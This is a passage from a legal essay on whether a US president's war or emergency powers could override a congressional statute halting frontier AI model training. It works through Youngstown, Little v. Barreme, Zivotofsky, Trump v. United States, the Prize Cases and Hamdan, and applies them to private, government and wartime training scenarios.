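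It is less clear how far superintendence extends. In 1860 Congress funded an aqueduct to bring water to Washington and specified that Captain Montgomery Meigs, an army engineer, supervise the work. President James Buchanan insisted that he could assign Meigs elsewhere. Barron and Lederman are not persuaded that the president must control every decision an officer makes, at least on a civilian project that Congress could have given to another department. They find the president's argument stronger for distinctly military decisions. *Congress's Power over Military Offices* goes further and rejects the usual assumption that the president has more control over military offices than over civilian ones, though it accepts that he must have some power to direct forces in the field.

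The example statute largely avoids this problem, because the Director commands no troops. The president remains at the top of the military chain of command, but Congress has forbidden one thing he might order.

The president would therefore need a power over the content of military decisions that Congress cannot limit, and Barron and Lederman found much less support for that. By their account, no president unequivocally claimed such a power until 1950, and later presidents did so inconsistently. They also found that the Supreme Court had never held that a statute limiting the president's conduct of war violated his powers as commander in chief.

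The usual practical objection is that if Congress can regulate everything, it could forbid a division to cross a river tomorrow, and no army can fight that way. Barron and Lederman answer that Congress has often regulated wars in progress without disaster. A president can also veto a foolish bill. In 1973 Congress went much further than stopping a division at a river when it cut off money for all American combat in Indochina from 15 August. President Nixon signed the legislation, and the bombing of Cambodia ended on that date.

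Barron and Lederman also allow for two possible exceptions in emergencies. When the Civil War began in April 1861, Congress was not in session. President Lincoln enlarged the army and spent money that Congress had not appropriated, and in July Congress approved his actions at his request. Barron and Lederman see some precedent here for a president who breaks a statutory limit while acting in place of an absent Congress. They add that a president might have grounds to disregard a restriction if that were truly necessary to preserve the nation, but they think no such case has ever arisen. The first exception would help little with a training run that lasts for months, because the president could call Congress back within days. The second might help him more, but he would have to show that the country's survival depended on finishing the new model.

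### An order that went beyond the statute

The oldest Supreme Court case on the subject is also one of the best for Congress. In 1799 the United States was fighting an undeclared naval war with France. Congress had banned trade with France and authorised the navy to stop American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told its captains to stop ships sailing from French ports as well. In December, Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish*, which had left a French port in the Caribbean. He thought it was American, but it was Danish, and the owners sued him.

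In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Chief Justice John Marshall held that Little, an officer who had followed the president's instructions in seizing a ship leaving a French port, had to pay damages. Marshall was at first inclined to excuse him for obeying orders, but his colleagues persuaded him that the instructions could not make an unlawful seizure lawful. Marshall thought the president might have been able to order such seizures on his own authority if Congress had said nothing. But Congress had authorised the seizure of ships going to French ports, and he took that to exclude the seizure of ships leaving them.

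*Little* supports Congress because Marshall enforced the limit during actual fighting, and because he inferred it from a grant of authority, whereas the example statute contains an express ban. Justice Clark relied on *Little* in the steel case and wrote that he knew of no later Supreme Court ruling to the contrary.

But nobody argued in *Little* that the president had a preclusive power, so Marshall did not have to reject one. The Constitution also gives Congress an express power to make rules about captures, and seizing a ship is a capture. Vladeck (2007), in *Congress, the Commander-in-Chief, and the Separation of Powers After Hamdan*, concludes that courts should look at the particular power Congress used. A valid statute binds the president where the Constitution plainly assigns the subject to Congress, as it does captures. *Little* settles less where neither branch has an obvious claim.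 Under this approach, case A is easy because Congress has the commerce power. Cases B and C depend on whether a judge sees a ban on military training as a rule about raising, equipping and regulating the forces, all of which the Constitution assigns to Congress.

A lower-court case from 1806 is closer to case A. William Smith, a son-in-law of former President Adams, was charged under the Neutrality Act with helping to launch a private military expedition against Spain's American colonies. He claimed that President Jefferson's administration had known and approved. Justice William Paterson, hearing the case in New York, ruled that this would be no defence, writing that the president cannot "authorize a person to do what the law forbids" (Morrison, 2025, *All the President's Men*). The jury still acquitted Smith. A jury might also acquit a company that kept training with the president's permission,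 but the company could not rely on that permission as a legal defence.

### Chase and the conduct of campaigns

Presidents' lawyers prefer to quote Chief Justice Salmon Chase. In 1864 a military commission in Indiana sentenced Lambdin Milligan, a civilian, to hang for conspiring against the Union. The Supreme Court freed him in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866). Five justices held that neither the president nor Congress could have a civilian tried by a military commission where the ordinary courts were open. Chase, writing for himself and the other three, thought Congress could have authorised the trial but had not.

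Chase reasoned that Congress can raise, support and govern armies and declare war, so it can also pass all laws essential to fighting a war well, except those that interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns." He wrote that those functions belong to the president as commander in chief.

Chase's exception became the usual authority for a preclusive war power, but it was dictum, which means that he did not need it to decide the case and later courts do not have to follow it. No statute had tried to direct a campaign, and Chase ruled against the government. The Court repeated the exception in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), again as dictum and again in a case that the president lost. Barron and Lederman think the Court was unwise to repeat it, because nobody knows where the conduct of a campaign ends, and executive branch lawyers will stretch the phrase in disputes that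 never reach a court.

In *Fleming v. Page* (1850), the Court said the commander in chief directs the forces "placed by law at his command" and uses them in the way he thinks will best defeat the enemy. This supports the president's choice of tactics, but the phrase "placed by law" suggests that Congress decides what he can fight with.

If Chase was right, Congress may not choose targets or plan an advance, and the president has a power over those decisions that Congress cannot limit. A court could recognise that power and still enforce a ban on developing a weapon. Chase started from Congress's power to raise and support armies, so his opinion is hard to use as authority for overriding a law based on that power.

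### When both branches have power

If a judge finds that the training run falls within the president's powers and the ban within Congress's, the president loses under Jackson's third tier, because the judge subtracts from the president's powers everything that Congress may regulate. Rosen (2007), in *Revisiting Youngstown*, calls the assumption that Congress prevails in such conflicts "categorical congressional supremacy" and argues that Jackson never justified it.

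Other rules for resolving such conflicts are possible. When a statute conflicts with a treaty, courts generally apply the later of the two. When two states have power over the same transaction, the Constitution often does not determine which state's law applies, so other legal rules or political bargaining must settle it. Judges sometimes weigh several factors, as the Supreme Court did when it ordered President Nixon to hand over the Watergate tapes. The Constitution expressly makes federal law supreme over state law, but no similar clause covers a conflict between a statute and a military order. Rosen argues that nobody has properly made the case for Congress always winning, and that Jackson's own remarks on command were too uncertain to settle the matter, though he doesn't claim that Congress should lose.

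The choice of rule could decide case C. If judges weighed the factors, a president fighting an authorised war could argue that the enemy was about to deploy a better model and that this danger should outweigh the ban. If they applied whichever came later, the statute or the president's order, he could issue a new order after the statute passed. Congress would then have to pass the ban again, probably over his veto, and he could issue another order.

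That last result suggests a justification for Jackson's rule. A president takes part in making a statute because he can veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. If he could then cancel the statute by order, his veto would in effect become final. The Constitution also requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and those laws include any statute within Congress's powers. This seems a better justification than anything in Jackson's concurrence, and it answers much of Rosen's criticism.

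Precedent also favours Congress. In a footnote in *Hamdan*, the Court wrote that the president may not disregard limits that Congress, in the proper exercise of its own war powers, has placed on him. Rosen concedes that this statement was necessary to the result, and so not dictum, but objects that the justices gave the point little thought and that the government had not challenged Jackson's framework. Those are reasons for the Supreme Court to reconsider, but a lower court would have to follow *Hamdan*.

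### The Jerusalem passport

The best precedent for a president who defies a statute is a case about a child's passport. Menachem Zivotofsky was born in Jerusalem in 2002 to American parents. A statute passed that year allowed Americans born in the city to have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth. Every president since Truman had declined to recognise any country's sovereignty over Jerusalem, so the State Department refused to record "Israel" and put only "Jerusalem" on the passport.

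In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court placed the president's refusal to follow a statute in tier three and still ruled for him. Justice Anthony Kennedy held that the president alone decides which governments the United States recognises and what territory it accepts as theirs. He relied on the president's power to receive ambassadors, his roles in making treaties and appointing ambassadors, and the country's need for a single position on recognition. The statute was invalid because it would have forced the president to contradict his own position in an official document. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs.

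The case helps the override claim in one respect. Kennedy found an exclusive power in a clause that merely has the president "receive Ambassadors". A president could argue that the words "Commander in Chief" grant power much more clearly, and that an army needs a single commander at least as much as diplomacy needs a single voice.

*Zivotofsky v. Kerry* is hard to extend to a training ban because the Constitution gives Congress several powers over the armed forces but none to recognise foreign governments. A training ban also doesn't make the president say anything he disagrees with. And the Court rejected the broader argument that the president has exclusive authority over all diplomatic relations. Kennedy wrote that the president remains subject to the ordinary checks of Congress in foreign affairs, and noted that Congress could still impose a trade embargo or refuse to confirm an ambassador.

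### The immunity ruling of 2024

Jackson had used the phrase "conclusive and preclusive" as a warning, but Chief Justice Roberts made it part of a legal test in the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. United States* (2024). A grand jury had indicted Donald Trump on four counts for his attempts to stay in office after losing the 2020 election, and he claimed immunity for what he had done as president. Six justices agreed that former presidents have at least some immunity for official acts. The immunity is absolute for acts within a president's "conclusive and preclusive" authority. Roberts reasoned that Congress cannot criminalize an act it cannot regulate, and that courts cannot examine such an act either.

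He gave three main examples:

- Pardons. After the Civil War, Congress tried to stop people from using a presidential pardon to recover confiscated property, and the Court struck the law down in 1872.
- The removal of executive officers whom the president has appointed. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns how far that power extends.
- The recognition of foreign governments, for which he cited *Zivotofsky*.

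Later in the opinion, Roberts added the Justice Department's decisions about whom to investigate and prosecute.

Roberts mentioned command of the armed forces only in a general description of the president's duties, but Delahunty and Yoo list it first among the core powers that the Court recognised as exclusive. That reading is hard to defend because the same description includes duties that are not preclusive. It lists making treaties and appointing ambassadors, which need the Senate's consent, and managing matters related to trade, although the government conceded in *Learning Resources* that presidents have no tariff power of their own in peacetime.

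On the other hand, Roberts did not present his examples as a complete list, and he did not say that command is shared with Congress. The ruling does not settle the war powers question, but it changes what follows if the president wins that argument. If a future court puts a military training run in the preclusive category, judges will have very little left to review.

Critics noticed that Roberts had quoted Jackson selectively. His opinion refers to the steel case a dozen times, according to *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026), but omits Jackson's advice to examine claims of preclusive power with caution. Vladeck calls the ruling as broad an endorsement of such power as any Supreme Court majority has issued, and in 2024 he predicted that government lawyers would rely on it well beyond criminal cases.

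### How lawyers have used the ruling since

In February 2025, within weeks of returning to office, Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, who led an agency that protects whistleblowers, although a statute allowed his removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The administration cited the immunity ruling to defend such dismissals. An appeals court initially left in place an order returning Dellinger to his job, with Judge Gregory Katsas dissenting.

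The administration went further in two cases about an order to withhold federal funds from institutions that provided gender-affirming care to minors. It argued that under the 2024 ruling, courts could not supervise the president's policy directions to his subordinates. Judges in Maryland and Washington State still blocked the policy while the cases continued. Morrison wrote in August 2025 that the administration might be moving towards claiming that courts can never review a president's orders about carrying out the law.

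The 2026 essay *Power and Immunity* argues that neither lower courts nor government lawyers may read the ruling that way. Roberts cited the steel case with approval, including Black's rule on where presidential power comes from, and he gave Truman's seizure as an example of a president exceeding his authority. If presidential orders were beyond review, the Court could not have decided the steel case. This reading of the opinion is persuasive, though the Supreme Court is free to extend its ruling.

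Morrison's distinction between two kinds of immunity is the most useful analysis for a training ban. The first belongs to the president personally and protects him from prosecution even for acts that Congress may forbid, but it does not protect the people who carry out his orders. The second applies when Congress had no power to forbid the act, so it protects everyone who acts on the president's instructions, against injunctions as well as prosecution.

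In cases B and C, the president might well escape prosecution for ordering the training to continue, whatever a court thought of his war powers, but his immunity would not show that the order was lawful. The Secretary of Defense and the contractors would be protected only if the command were preclusive. Otherwise a court could order them to stop, as the courts ordered Secretary Sawyer to give up the steel mills.

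Case A raises a different problem because the president may have exclusive control over decisions to prosecute. If so, he could tell the Justice Department to leave the company alone, and Congress might be unable to force a prosecution. The company would still be breaking the law, and a later administration could bring charges if the time limit had not expired. Morrison warns that Roberts's reasoning could extend this exclusive control to all enforcement of federal law, which would contradict earlier cases allowing Congress to limit how agencies use their enforcement powers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined most of the opinion, wrote that she did not understand it to go that far.

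Morrison finds that even the Office of Legal Counsel's most extreme opinions never treated the president's power over military force as wholly preclusive. But he thinks a determined president could appoint someone willing to write an opinion that did. An executive order of February 2025 already forbids executive branch employees to advance, as the position of the United States, a legal interpretation that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. Engineers in case B might therefore receive written assurance that the ban did not apply to them. Even if a court later rejected that advice, the engineers would have some protection for having followed it. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute interrogators who had relied in good faith on its earlier legal advice, even though it had since withdrawn that advice.

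## Would a president's war powers reach a training run?

A president who persuades a court that Congress cannot limit some of his war powers still has to show that those powers include training an AI model. Against the example statute, the override claim has four premises:

1. The president has some war power that Congress cannot limit.
2. That power covers developing the means of war as well as using them.
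3. A frontier training run is the development of a means of war.
4. The example statute impairs the power.

Unless all four hold, the court still subtracts Congress's powers from the president's, and he loses if Congress had the power to pass the ban.

The first premise is much the same in all three cases. Nearly everyone accepts a narrow version, under which Congress cannot put someone else in charge of the armed forces, but scholars dispute the broader ones. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the view most favourable to the president lets him start and wage war when he judges that the country's interests call for it. Even that view may not hold where a statute restricts him. If a court went further and held that Congress cannot control how the armed forces fight, whether the training could continue would depend on the other three premises.

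### A company's model and the steel mills

The claim is weakest in case A, because a private training run closely resembles a private steel mill. A company trains a frontier model to sell to businesses and the public, and the president's declaration that defence needs it does not make the run a weapons programme. Truman had better evidence in 1952, because he could show how much of the mills' output was already going into ammunition and other military equipment. Nobody can be sure what a half-trained model will be able to do, let alone how much the armed forces will depend on it.

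Even if the president's command includes developing weapons, he commands the armed forces, and the company's engineers do not belong to them. Jackson concluded that a commander may not, without support in law, "seize persons or property because they are important or even essential" to the military.

The president's lawyers would reply that he is seizing nothing and is only permitting the company to do what it already wants to do. Case A is easier on the company than the seizure was on the steel firms, but it requires a different power, the power to excuse someone from obeying a statute. English kings claimed this as the dispensing power. James II used it to appoint Catholic officers whom a statute excluded, and Parliament condemned the practice in the Bill of Rights of 1689. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), a dispute over payments to mail contractors, the Supreme Court wrote that no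 part of the Constitution supports a presidential dispensing power.

The fourth premise also fails, because the armed forces can keep using the company's existing models, and being commander in chief does not entitle the president to a product the company has not yet made.

A president might try to turn case A into case B by bringing the work inside the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project, under direct government control, to build artificial general intelligence. Such a project could use so much of the available computing power that nobody else could do frontier training. But the president would need a statute to take over an unwilling company, as Truman learned in *Youngstown*. A willing company could sell its unfinished model to the Defense Department, but the example statute also covers the department.

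### The government's own project

The third premise is much stronger in case B, because the armed forces own the project and want the model for themselves. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) aimed to accelerate American "military AI dominance". Hegseth has said the department will pursue its own computing power on its bases, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Foreign governments might well take such a project for a weapons programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that other nations could see a US national project as a Manhattan Project for AI.

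The more a training run looks like a weapons programme, the more clearly it falls within Congress's power to raise and equip the forces. Jackson wrote of the president that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command", and that Congress may decide "in what manner and by what means" the government spends money on military procurement. The president can answer that a peacetime ban on development limits wartime command, because commanders fight with whatever their engineers built years earlier. That is true, but if it made development part of command, Congress could not have restricted research on small warheads or tests of anti-satellite missiles, and its yearly choices among weapons would be little more than advice.

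A narrower version of the argument is more plausible. The president could concede that Congress decides what resources the armed forces get, but insist that the commander decides how to use the engineers, chips and money once Congress has supplied them. *The Commander-in-Chief and the Necessities of War* (Dehn, 2011) offers a test. Dehn, an Army officer who taught law at West Point, thinks Congress may make general rules that restrict a commander's choice of strategy and tactics, but may not tell him to attack a particular position from the north, because an instruction for one time and place is not a "rule" for governing the forces.

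By that standard the example statute is a rule, because it applies to every training run above a certain size, whoever conducts it, for as long as the Act is in force. The president could object that the Director's certificate will in practice stop one known project on one known day, but every general rule first takes effect in some particular case. Even a ban that named the project would have better support than an order to attack from the north, because Congress routinely decides which weapons to fund.

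The fourth premise is also doubtful in peacetime. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a law that put Richard Nixon's presidential papers in government custody. The Court asked how far the law prevented the executive branch from doing its constitutional job, and whether an overriding need justified any disruption. Under the example statute, the forces would keep every weapon and model they have and forgo a future tool that no current operation depends on.

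Recent disputes over government AI projects start with an easier question, whether a president can launch one without Congress. President Trump's Genesis Mission directs agencies to share decades of scientific data for AI research, subject to available funding. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI*, a legal commentary, asks whether a president can launch a project he compares to the Manhattan Project by executive order alone, or whether its scale and novelty require Congress to authorise it. If a president's power to start such a project is uncertain when Congress has said nothing, his power to continue one that Congress has banned must be weaker.

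The department seems to distinguish between its own rules and Congress's. Hegseth promised a "wartime approach" to people and policies that slow down AI, and he set up a team to remove barriers. According to Air University, the team may waive "nonstatutory requirements". Even in this push for speed, the department did not give its staff authority to waive statutes, though it conceded nothing about the president's constitutional powers.

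### A new model in wartime

Case C is the hardest. The president is now directing forces against a foreign enemy, where Jackson would give him the most latitude, and Congress has voted for the war. If Chief Justice Chase was right that Congress cannot interfere with the conduct of campaigns, that limit could apply here because a campaign is under way. The statute might also do real harm, because the enemy could field a better model while the law keeps American engineers from training one.

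Even so, the second premise remains weak for a new model. Congress equips the forces in wartime as well as in peacetime, and a training run that takes months is more like building a ship than sailing one. Authorising a war also does not free the president from every limit on how to fight it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that in *Little v. Barreme* the Supreme Court gave no effect to ship-seizure orders that went beyond a statute, even though Congress had approved the hostilities, as it has in case C.

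The president's best reply is that the seizure of ships was minor, whereas losing this war could be catastrophic. But the size of the danger does not show that training is part of command. The danger is a reason for Congress to lift the ban, and a Congress that has just voted for war will probably take that reason seriously.

The claim would be weaker if the president had started the war himself. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argued in 2026 that Trump's war on Iran was unconstitutional because Congress had played no part in launching it. Even if such a war is illegal, the president still commands the troops fighting it. But if the war let him override a statute at home, he could escape a law by starting a war, which is close to the doctrine Jackson called sinister.

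### Adjusting a model already in use

The armed forces will also want to change models they already use in operations. Lawfare, for example, describes the deployment of xAI's Grok across classified Pentagon networks. Engineers can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small amount of new material. If the enemy repainted its vehicles or changed its radio signals and an American model stopped recognising them, engineers might correct it overnight with a few thousand new examples and far less computing than the original training took.

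The president has a much stronger claim to override a halt on training when the purpose is to correct a targeting system after the enemy changes its methods. Such a correction is part of fighting, like a gunner adjusting his aim after a miss, and it resembles what Justice Black called "day-to-day fighting in a theater of war". A statute that forbade it would impair an operation already under way.

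The law could separate fine-tuning from new training in several ways:

- **By computing used.** This is the easiest line to check, and the example statute already exempts runs below a fixed size. But some further training of existing models is itself very large, and the armed forces could divide a big run into many small ones.
- **By the resulting capability.** A change would count as new training if it produced a model at or beyond the previous frontier. This follows the danger most closely, but engineers may not know the answer until they have finished.
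- **By military purpose.** A change would be operational if a commander needed it for a current operation and its effect was limited to that task. This fits the cases on command best, though it leaves the armed forces to describe their own purposes.

A court would probably combine the last two. It could treat a narrow change to a deployed model as part of the military campaign, and a general increase in the model's abilities as the development of a new model. A system that learns every night from the day's fighting would be harder to classify. Each update would be small, but after a year the system might be more capable than any model that existed when the war began.

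Congress could reduce the risk by exempting narrow updates to deployed models and capping the total computing power those updates use. Without such an exemption, a judge could still hold the ban invalid only as applied to battlefield adjustments and leave the rest in force. The president could then order those adjustments to existing models, but the ban on training new ones would still apply.

### Force against force

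A president who cannot justify a training run as part of his military command may argue instead from necessity, claiming that he must be able to save the country in an emergency regardless of any statute. This argument has a respectable origin in the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed changing Congress's power from "make" war to "declare" war so that the president could repel sudden attacks.

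The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *Prize Cases* (1863). After Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861, President Lincoln ordered a blockade of Southern ports while Congress was out of session. Owners of ships captured under the blockade argued that the captures were unlawful because Congress had not declared war, but the Court rejected that argument five to four. Justice Robert Grier wrote that a president facing an invasion is "bound to resist force by force" without waiting for special authority from Congress, and that the same applies to a rebellion. The president also decides how much force the crisis demands.

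That language is broad, but Grier also wrote that the president has no power to start a war. He cited laws of 1795 and 1807 that let the president use the militia and the armed forces against invasion and insurrection. Dehn therefore reads the decision as resting on powers Congress had granted and on the international law of war. Other scholars think those statutes mattered less, and Grier's remark about not waiting for Congress partly supports them. On either reading, Lincoln was using force against an enemy that had attacked, and the Court did not hold that he could disregard a statute forbidding the blockade.

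### Lincoln and the laws he might have broken

Lincoln's other actions in 1861 come closer to the override claim. In his *July 4th Message to Congress* (1861), he described his first call for militia and the blockade as strictly legal. He was less sure about his actions in May, when he called for three-year volunteers and added more than 22,000 men to the regular army and 18,000 to the navy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, but Lincoln wrote that he had taken these steps "whether strictly legal or not", trusting Congress to ratify them. He also believed that Congress could have authorised everything he had done.

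In the message's best-known passage, on his suspension of habeas corpus, Lincoln asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted, and the government fall to pieces, to avoid breaking that one. Presidents' defenders often quote the question, but Lincoln went on to say he did not believe he had broken any law. He argued that the Constitution allows suspension during a rebellion without specifying who may order it.

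Congress approved Lincoln's military measures in an Act of 6 August 1861, whose main purpose was to raise privates' pay to $13 a month. The third section made his orders on the army, navy, militia and volunteers as valid as if Congress had authorised them in advance. It did not mention habeas corpus. Grier later wrote that if Lincoln had needed Congress's permission for the blockade, its later approval cured the defect.

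Even Yoo, who admires Lincoln's broad use of presidential power, accepts in *Lincoln at War* (2013) that Congress alone controlled the size and shape of the military, and that Lincoln did not refuse to obey any act of Congress. The second point is slightly generous, since statutes had fixed the size of the regular army. But Lincoln acted while Congress was away, told it what he had done and asked for approval. A president defending a training run under the example statute would be acting after Congress had considered the subject and forbidden the run. Like Lincoln, he could ask Congress for approval, but he would have to stop the run in the meantime to obey the law.

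### Three kinds of necessity

Dehn separates three ideas that presidents' lawyers often conflate. One of them, military necessity, allows any measure reasonably calculated to defeat the enemy that no applicable law prohibits. It gives a commander wide discretion but no power to override a ban.

Public necessity goes further. It resembles the old rule that someone may pull down a neighbour's house to stop a fire from spreading. Dehn argues that in urgent wartime circumstances it can justify overriding some private, statutory and even constitutional rights. But it cannot justify breaking a law that Congress clearly wrote for that emergency, because Congress has already weighed the competing interests.

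Because the example statute addresses a dangerous AI model but does not mention war, the president could argue that Congress planned for a different emergency from the one he faces. The strong draft applies "in peace and in war", which rules out most of that argument. Even under the example statute, he would need to show an immediate danger that continuing the training could avert, and a training run that takes months usually leaves time to consult Congress.

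The third idea, which Dehn calls governmental necessity, would let the president temporarily break any law when the nation's existence is at stake, provided that he tells Congress and Congress later approves. Dehn seriously doubts that the Constitution contains such a power. Nobody can define it in advance, and its use would depend on Congress's political judgement rather than a legal standard. He also cites Harold Koh's finding that the president nearly always wins in foreign affairs, partly because Congress rarely manages to pass a statute against him. In the example here, Congress would already have passed a statute but would still have to get it enforced.

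### Is a rival's lead an attack?

Officials describe AI as a contest the country must not lose. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. In the January memo, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race and "therefore speed wins", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. A president could build an emergency argument from these statements. If the first country to build a far superior model could disable its rivals' defences, it might be too late to resist once an attack began, so he would have to act while the rival was still training.

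The worry is serious, but it depends on the prediction that sole possession of powerful AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way in every sphere indefinitely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) conclude that it is not at all clear such an advantage is possible. The leading country would need to reduce the harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept.

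The *Prize Cases* allowed the president to resist force, and a lead in AI is not force. In *Ex parte Milligan* the Court held that even a threatened invasion could not justify martial law, because the necessity "must be actual and present". That ruling concerned the trial of a civilian, so it does not settle how a president may prepare for a foreign threat, but it makes it difficult to treat a rival's research programme as an emergency that suspends statutes. Trump's own account would not support a claim of emergency, since he told the United Nations that the United States was leading China "by a lot".

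If a lead in AI training counted as an attack, a rival that went to war over an American lead could claim to be defending itself, and no American president is likely to accept that. Patell and Guest warn that a rival might see such a lead as a threat to its survival and consider a preventive war, although experts differ widely on how likely that is.

An actual attack using AI would be different. If a rival used a model to shut down American power stations, the president could respond at once with the forces and models available, and he would have a strong argument for adjusting those models. He would still have to explain how training a new model could help when it might not be ready for months.

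### Two claims of survival

Supporters of the stop can also claim to be protecting national survival. Senator Sanders said in September 2026 that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites experts who warn of harms as severe as human extinction. It adds that a government project without enough caution or security could damage national security more than private development would.

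Hegseth told commanders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. A Congress that passed the example statute would have judged the opposite, at least after a model had shown a danger sign.

A president who wants to stop AI could also appeal to necessity. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* proposes using the war power against dangerous AI and suggests that, in a true emergency, a president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling against it. It cites Lincoln's question about "all the laws but one". If that reasoning is sound, one president could defy a statute to continue training and the next could defy one to halt it, each in the name of survival. An appeal to necessity does not establish which danger is greater,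 so the Constitution has to determine who decides that.

The Constitution gives Congress most of the relevant decisions, including going to war and raising armies, and the president takes part through his veto. Justice Jackson thought that emergency powers were compatible with free government "only when their control is lodged elsewhere than in the Executive who exercises them." His example was wartime Britain, where ministers had enormous powers, but Parliament had granted those powers and could dismiss the ministers.

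That control is particularly worth keeping over AI because a general-purpose model can also be used to watch citizens and do the work of officials, while a missile is of little use in governing the country. Rozenshtein (2025) warns in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could greatly enlarge presidential power. If the government had gathered frontier training into a single project, a president who won the override claim would control the most capable model and could build the next one without being bound by Congress's limits.

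The strongest argument for the president is that he may know more than Congress and can act faster. Intelligence agencies might discover, for example, that a rival's model is about to surpass every American one. But he can show members of Congress that evidence in secret, and because training runs are long, a few days' delay would matter less than it would during an invasion. A more serious problem is that Congress might be unable to act on what it learns. Under the Senate's current rules, 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill, so a minority could keep the ban in force even after most members thought the ban was dangerous. Congress could guard against this by making the ban expire unless it votes to renew it, or by guaranteeing a quick vote on any presidential request to lift it.

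## How have courts ruled on national-security claims since 1952?

Presidents have often argued in court that national security justified an act that a newspaper, a prisoner or a state government considered illegal, and the Supreme Court has rejected several of the best-known claims. Most of those rulings depended on the wording of a statute or on someone's constitutional rights. Only a few bear directly on a law halting AI training, and no president has asked a court to let him break a ban on military research.

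### Newspapers and wiretaps

On 13 June 1971 *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the history, had copied it. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *Times*, and then *The Washington Post*, from printing more. No statute authorized such an order, so the government relied on the president's power over foreign affairs and his position as commander in chief.

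In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, although American troops were still fighting in Vietnam. A short unsigned opinion held that the government had not met the heavy burden the First Amendment places on anyone trying to prevent publication. Justice Thurgood Marshall relied instead on the separation of powers. While writing the Espionage Act in 1917, Congress had rejected a proposal to let the president ban the publication of defence information in wartime. Marshall thought a court should not supply a power that Congress had refused. In the steel case, Justice Frankfurter had relied in much the same way on Congress's rejection of an amendment that would have allowed seizures.

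Justices Potter Stewart and Byron White believed that publishing some of the papers would harm the country, but they voted for the newspapers because they could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Erwin Griswold, who had argued the case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication.

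The next year the Court considered a claim about surveillance. Prosecutors had charged Lawrence Plamondon with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the government admitted recording him on a wiretap without a warrant. Attorney General John Mitchell had approved the tap to protect the country from domestic groups that he said were trying to attack the government. Judge Damon Keith ordered the government to disclose the recordings to Plamondon, and the case became known as the Keith case.

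All eight justices who took part in *United States v. United States District Court* (1972) ruled against the government. Justice Lewis Powell held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for domestic security surveillance, though a year earlier, as a private lawyer, he had publicly defended wiretapping without one. The government had argued that security matters were too subtle and complex for judges to evaluate. Powell answered that if senior officials could not explain a threat to a judge, one might doubt whether they had good grounds for the wiretap. He left open whether the president needed a warrant to watch foreign powers and their agents.

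Keith also shows a risk in drafting a law to halt AI training. The 1968 wiretap law said that nothing in it limited the president's constitutional power to protect the nation. The government treated that clause as permission, but Powell held that it left the president's powers unchanged. Congress repealed the clause in 1978. A similar clause in a training ban, though it might look harmless, could move a military project from tier three to tier two.

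### The Guantánamo cases

*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) is the closest the Supreme Court has come to the dispute in case C. American allies captured Salim Hamdan, a driver for Osama bin Laden, in Afghanistan in November 2001, during a conflict that Congress had authorised. President George W. Bush wanted a military commission at Guantánamo Bay to try him for conspiracy. The commission's rules allowed officers to exclude Hamdan from parts of his trial and withhold evidence from him.

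Congress had required in the Uniform Code of Military Justice that the rules for different kinds of military trial be uniform "insofar as practicable". Bush had decided that the ordinary rules would not work for terrorism suspects. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a majority of five to three, found nothing in the record showing that court-martial rules would be impracticable for Hamdan. The government's only explanation was the danger of international terrorism, which Stevens took seriously but did not think required different rules. He also held that the commission violated the Geneva Conventions, which the Code required it to respect.

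Stevens wrote in footnote 23 that a president may not disregard valid limits on his war powers, but that rule does not establish that any particular limit is valid. The government did not dispute the rule. Bush's lawyers had claimed in secret memos that a president could override such limits, but they did not ask the justices to accept that claim.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote the majority needed, placed the case in tier three. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, placed it in tier one because he read the 2001 authorisation of force as permitting the commissions. He would also have deferred heavily to Bush's judgement. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that Bush could ask Congress for the authority he wanted. Bush did, and Congress passed the Military Commissions Act within four months.

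That Act also barred foreign prisoners at Guantánamo from asking a federal court to review their detention. One of them was Lakhdar Boumediene, whom Bosnian police had arrested in 2001 over an alleged plot against the American embassy in Sarajevo. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court held by five to four that the Constitution's protection of habeas corpus applied at Guantánamo and that the more limited review Congress had provided in the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 was an inadequate substitute. This was a tier-one case because Congress had agreed with the president, and the president lost because neither branch had the power to take that right away. The decision is good evidence that courts will rule against the government on a wartime matter, but it is no evidence that Congress can restrain a president. In case A, it might even help the company if the company claimed that the training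 ban violated its rights.

### An order to the Texas courts

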